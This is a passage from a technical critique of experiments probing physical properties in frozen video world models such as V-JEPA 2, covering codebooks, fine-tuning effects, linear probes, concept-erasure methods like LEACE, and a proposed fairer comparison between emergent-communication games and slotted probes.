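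The comparison with random noise doesn't help either. Liu reports that the symbols carry 3.6 to 11.7 million times as much information about the activities as about groups of noise inputs. The noise baseline was effectively zero, so these ratios are just the measured information about the activities divided by 10⁻⁸, the constant that prevents division by zero.

#### Does the structure belong to the backbone?

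Liu argues that any structure in the symbols is "attributable entirely" to V-JEPA 2, because the encoder can't adapt and the codebook gets no labels. This is right about information, since the symbols can't contain anything about a video that isn't in its features. But the features weren't necessarily divided into groups already, because a codebook divides even a perfectly smooth spread of points into cells, as a ruler divides a line into centimetres.

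The added parts, the projection and the codebook, probably did much of the grouping. The loss measures the squared distance between the shortened vectors and their reference vectors, and in the training record it fell from 0.0086 to below 0.0001 in the first 200 steps. The features were fixed, so this drop of about 99% came from the added parts. The projection learned to gather the vectors around a few points, which lowers the loss.

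The result also depended on design choices. With two of the three training settings, nearly all vectors were assigned to one symbol. In an earlier version that averaged the patches of each frame, the difference between archery and bowling was not significant (p = 0.357). Every version used the same V-JEPA 2 model.

Liu also interprets the dominance of symbol 5 as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions in a compact space of shared physics. A simpler explanation is that Liu gave each video the most common symbol among its patches. The patches were spread over about five symbols, and this method ignores all but one of them, so a symbol that mainly marks background could be the most common in every activity. Repeating the test on an untrained V-JEPA 2 would show whether the pattern depends on pretraining.

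We would learn little about physical variables even from a reliable difference between activities, because archery and bowling differ not only in grip but also in setting (archery is usually outdoors and bowling indoors), objects and background colours. Liu concedes that the experiment can't separate these differences. In the ramp and collision videos, by contrast, each property varies independently of the other and of the scenery.

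Liu's codebook was also not trained to represent any particular property, whereas the first position in the compositional ramp codes carried information about elasticity (1.08 on average). The videos and backbones differ too much for a direct comparison, but the loss is the obvious reason the ramp symbols encode elasticity instead of, say, lighting. Training an unsupervised codebook on the ramp videos would test this.

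### How much the test changes the network

Freezing the backbone prevents the test from changing the features, but the parts on top can still learn the property from the labels. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, compared methods that adapt a network to very different degrees. The networks had learned to predict the next state of a physical system, and each method was then used to predict a quantity that was not a training target. For orbits this was the force on a planet, and for three simulations of gas in and around stars it was the total internal energy. All the test simulations had settings outside the training range, such as new star masses or gas densities.

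The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| | Orbits | Turbulent gas | Red supergiant | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw inputs | 65.2% | 58.5% | 88.2% | 142.1% |
| Linear probe on frozen network | 24.5% | 36.9% | 18.2% | 140.4% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 32.5% | 23.4% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 41.2% | 21.1% | 18.3% |

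On orbits, the correlation between predicted and true forces was 0.91 with the frozen network and 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned network would conclude that it had learned nothing about force. On the supernova, fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.71, so the same person would credit the original network with information that a linear probe couldn't find in it. Internò and colleagues compare this to the observer effect, in which measuring something changes it.

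In the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the planet's speed and distance from the star harder to read from the most altered units, but not the star's mass. This is partly because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. In the gas experiments, the probes' labels came from the varied pretraining simulations. If the orbit labels did too, the probe's data included many star masses while the fine-tuning data had only one, and the comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of that difference in data.

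The evidence for a general rule is mixed. Fine-tuning did serious harm only on orbits, and on turbulent gas the version with a fine-tuned last layer had a lower error than the probe. On the supernova, the fine-tuned network predicted the energy of 27 new environments fairly well, so its competence was real, although Internò and colleagues describe it as hallucinated. That competence came from the labels, so it isn't evidence about the original network.

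#### When a linear probe should succeed

Internò and colleagues support the linear probe with a bound. Let ε be the network's error in predicting the next state x, and let K measure how sharply the physical quantity curves as the state changes. For time steps of length Δt, the squared error of the best fixed linear probe is at most

C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + a term of order Δt⁴

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. A network that predicts well should therefore allow a good linear readout of any quantity that is nearly linear in the state. The paper also concludes that the probe fails if the network predicts badly, but an upper limit on an error can't show that the error must be large.

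The red supergiant results don't follow the expected order either. Two networks with prediction errors of 0.04 and 0.05 gave probe errors above 90%, while a third with a prediction error of 0.09 gave a probe error of 25.6%. The probes read a middle layer in the third network and a late one in the other two, so the choice of layer may matter more than how well the network predicts.

The baseline on raw inputs has a different weakness, which is the form of its readout. In the turbulent gas, internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, summed over the whole picture, and pressure is one of the inputs. A readout that used the same weights at every point and summed the results could therefore be almost exactly right, apart from the change over one time step. The probe on the network had this form, but the baseline had a separate weight for each of 65,536 input values and got the energy wrong by 58.5%.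 The network's advantage may therefore come largely from the form of its probe.

A communication test falls between a linear probe and fine-tuning. It keeps the backbone frozen but trains many more weights than a linear probe does, with nonlinear steps between them. On the supernova, a small nonlinear probe on frozen features raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.48. The senders' encoder could produce a similar gain, and someone who compared the test only with a linear probe would then mistakenly attribute that gain to the messages.

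### What probes can do with separate properties

Probing has counterparts to all three operations that Kaszyński reserves for messages: querying one property, removing it, and reusing a frozen readout for a question about two properties. With one probe per property, a researcher can query each output separately. Comparing the two outputs answers the cross-property question without further training, whereas Kaszyński trained new receivers for it.

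Nobody has reported this test on the ramp videos, but we can estimate its accuracy. The linear probe for elasticity was typically off by about 0.06, on levels 0.2 apart. If the friction probe's error is twice as large, and both errors are normally distributed and independent of the true values, the comparison would be right about 97% of the time, excluding ties. The frozen messages reached 93.8%. The 97% estimate could be too high if the probes do worse on held-out combinations.

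#### Removing a property from a vector

If w holds the weights of a probe, the simplest way to remove the property's direction from the representation is to compute

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

The probe's weighted sum is then always 0. In the earlier representation (e + f, e − f), where e and f are elasticity and friction measured from their averages, the elasticity probe has weights (½, ½). Removing its direction leaves (f, −f), which eliminates elasticity and keeps friction intact, although neither property had its own activation.

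This works because elasticity and friction change the representation in perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that h = (e + f, f). The elasticity probe is now (1, −1), and removing its direction leaves f + e/2 in both activations. If e and f are uncorrelated and vary equally, a new probe still explains 20% of the variance in elasticity. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes this remaining information by repeating the process with new probes, as Joseph and colleagues did for direction of motion. In this example, the second round removes everything left, including friction.

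*LEACE* (2023) avoids this damage with a single calculation. Let a be the covariance between the representation and the property, w the weights of a least-squares probe, and μ the average representation. For one property, the method comes down to

h̃ = h − a [w · (h − μ)] / (w · a)

LEACE uses the probe to measure how much of the property is present, but subtracts along the direction a in which the property moves the representation. In the example, a points along (1, 0), so the result is (f, f) and the information about friction is unchanged. Afterwards, no linear predictor of the property can do better than a constant guess on cross-entropy or any other convex loss. LEACE makes the smallest average change that achieves this.

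*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, despite this guarantee, a linear score can still rank the two groups of a yes-or-no property after such a removal. For example, suppose every item in one group scores 0, while in the other group 90% score 1 and 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds, but an item from the second group outranks one from the first 90% of the time. Nonlinear information can also survive. LEACE would leave the one-hot symbols of code B unchanged because they have no covariance with elasticity or friction, although together the symbols determine both properties.

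#### Checking whether the network uses a property

Removal can also test whether the backbone itself relies on a property, which blanking a message can't. In *Amnesic Probing*, first released in 2020, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measured how its predictions changed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full argument as four conditions:

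1. The network contains the information.
2. Its performance drops after the removal.
3. The drop is larger than after removing the same amount of random information.
4. Adding the information back restores most of the performance.

*Probing via Prompting* applied a cruder version to GPT-2, a language model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. The researchers removed the 96 heads that mattered most for a given property. Removing the heads for entities, such as names of people and places, raised the cross-entropy of the model's next-word predictions by 4.22. If this is in nats, the probability of the correct word typically fell by a factor of about 68. Entities were the most important property by this measure, but ranking the properties by probe accuracy gave a different order.

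Losing two thirds of the heads would harm a language model in many ways, so the 4.22 can't all be due to entities. The paper warns that the removed heads may carry other information. Unchanged performance would be ambiguous too. Barez and colleagues point out that it doesn't show a property is unused, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route. They suggest also swapping the property's component between two inputs to see whether that is enough to change the output.

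The probe's mistakes also carry over to removal. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that even in a setting designed to favour the probe, the probe gave weight to features other than the concept. Correlated properties make this worse, and holding out combinations can create a correlation. If the five combinations with equal levels of elasticity and friction are held out of the ramp grid, the two properties have a correlation of −0.25 in the remaining 20. With levels numbered from 0 to 4, holding out (0, 3), (1, 0), (2, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 1) instead keeps the correlation at zero.

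In a large network, a property may also have no compact direction to remove, as with direction of motion in V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues also switched off attention between neighbouring parts of the video inside that network. A probe could still read direction of motion about as well as before when they switched off attention between nearby places, but did much worse when they switched off attention between nearby moments. With both switched off, it failed completely. These results show something about how V-JEPA 2 computes direction of motion that no experiment on finished messages could.

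#### A measure of shared directions

Another method removes nothing and measures how consistently changing a property shifts the representation. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) mirrors videos, which reverses left and right, and scores how far the resulting changes in the features share one direction across videos. Random directions score about 0.001. V-JEPA scored 0.031 and SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text, scored 0.0014, although linear probes read the direction of motion almost equally well from both, at 98.8% and 97.4%. The mirroring test therefore shows, without a sender or receiver, the kind of difference in organisation that Kaszyński expects only a communication test to reveal.

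### What remains special to messages

Messages still have an advantage for removing information. Blanking a symbol deletes all the information at that position, linear or not, so no new readout can recover it from there. Removing directions from a vector can leave information that a new readout could recover. But blanking a symbol only clears that position. Another position may carry the same information, and if the code mixes properties together, blanking one symbol removes some information about each of them.

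A message must also be complete before anyone knows which question will follow. A new receiver has only the symbols, not the full vector, so if it succeeds, a few bits are enough to answer the new question. Its training also shows how easily others can learn the code.

Training also determines how the parts of a message divide up the information, and nearly half the ramp runs with one sender produced a mixed code. The frequency of tidy codes could therefore be evidence about the features, but only if the same procedure produces fewer of them on features that lack the structure.

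A linear probe on pairs of videos can also learn from comparison labels without seeing a numerical value, so using these labels does not require messages.

### A fair comparison

Kaszyński compares messages of eight symbols with probes that read a thousand unrestricted numbers. A slotted probe would be a closer match. For each property, one trains a probe on the game's comparison labels, ranks the training videos by the probe's output, and cuts the ranking into five equal parts. Each video then gets one symbol for elasticity and one for friction. This message has the same capacity as one in the ramp game, and new receivers can train on it in the same way.

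If the elasticity probe's error is about 0.06, its symbol would be right for roughly nine balls in ten. PosDis would be high for any backbone from which both properties can be read, because the researcher assigns the positions. The slotted probe is therefore the baseline for a tidy message made without communication. To match the four-sender game, it would need four symbols per property, or 18.6 bits in total.

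The parts could then go back in one at a time:

1. Slotted linear probes.
2. Slotted probes on top of the game's encoder.
3. A sender and receiver without resets.
4. The full game with resets.

An improvement from step 1 to step 2 would be due to the encoder, and an improvement from step 2 to step 3 would be due to learning the code jointly with a receiver. All four steps should be tested on the same held-out combinations, on the cross-property question, and by blanking each position.

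The whole series should also run on an untrained copy of each backbone. If tidy codes are as common with the untrained copy as with the trained backbone, pretraining isn't the cause. Accuracy could still differ, because training may make the properties easier to read without affecting how senders divide them.

In a comparison game, shuffling the labels by giving every pair of videos a random answer produces contradictions (A above B, B above C, C above A) that no code could satisfy. It is better to give each video a random level for each property and derive the comparisons from those levels, much as control tasks give each word a fixed random label. Accuracy on the training videos then measures how much the system can memorise. If PosDis on those videos is also high, memorisation alone can produce a structured code.

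Changing the questions would test where the division into properties comes from. Receivers could compare the balls on elasticity plus friction and on elasticity minus friction, which a linear probe can also read if it can read the two original properties. If the senders gave the sum and the difference separate positions as often as they do the original properties, the division would come from the questions. If separate positions were more common for the original properties, and only on the trained backbone, that would be good evidence that pretraining had organised the features around elasticity and friction. On the 5 × 5 grid, the sum reveals a little about the difference, so each PosDis score should be judged against the best score an ideal code could reach.

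Twenty runs per condition would often be too few. The shares for two and four symbols on the ramp are 54% and 35%, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level requires about 106 runs of each. That many runs is feasible, since Kaszyński ran the communication experiments on a laptop and estimates that the whole study took about 120 GPU-hours.
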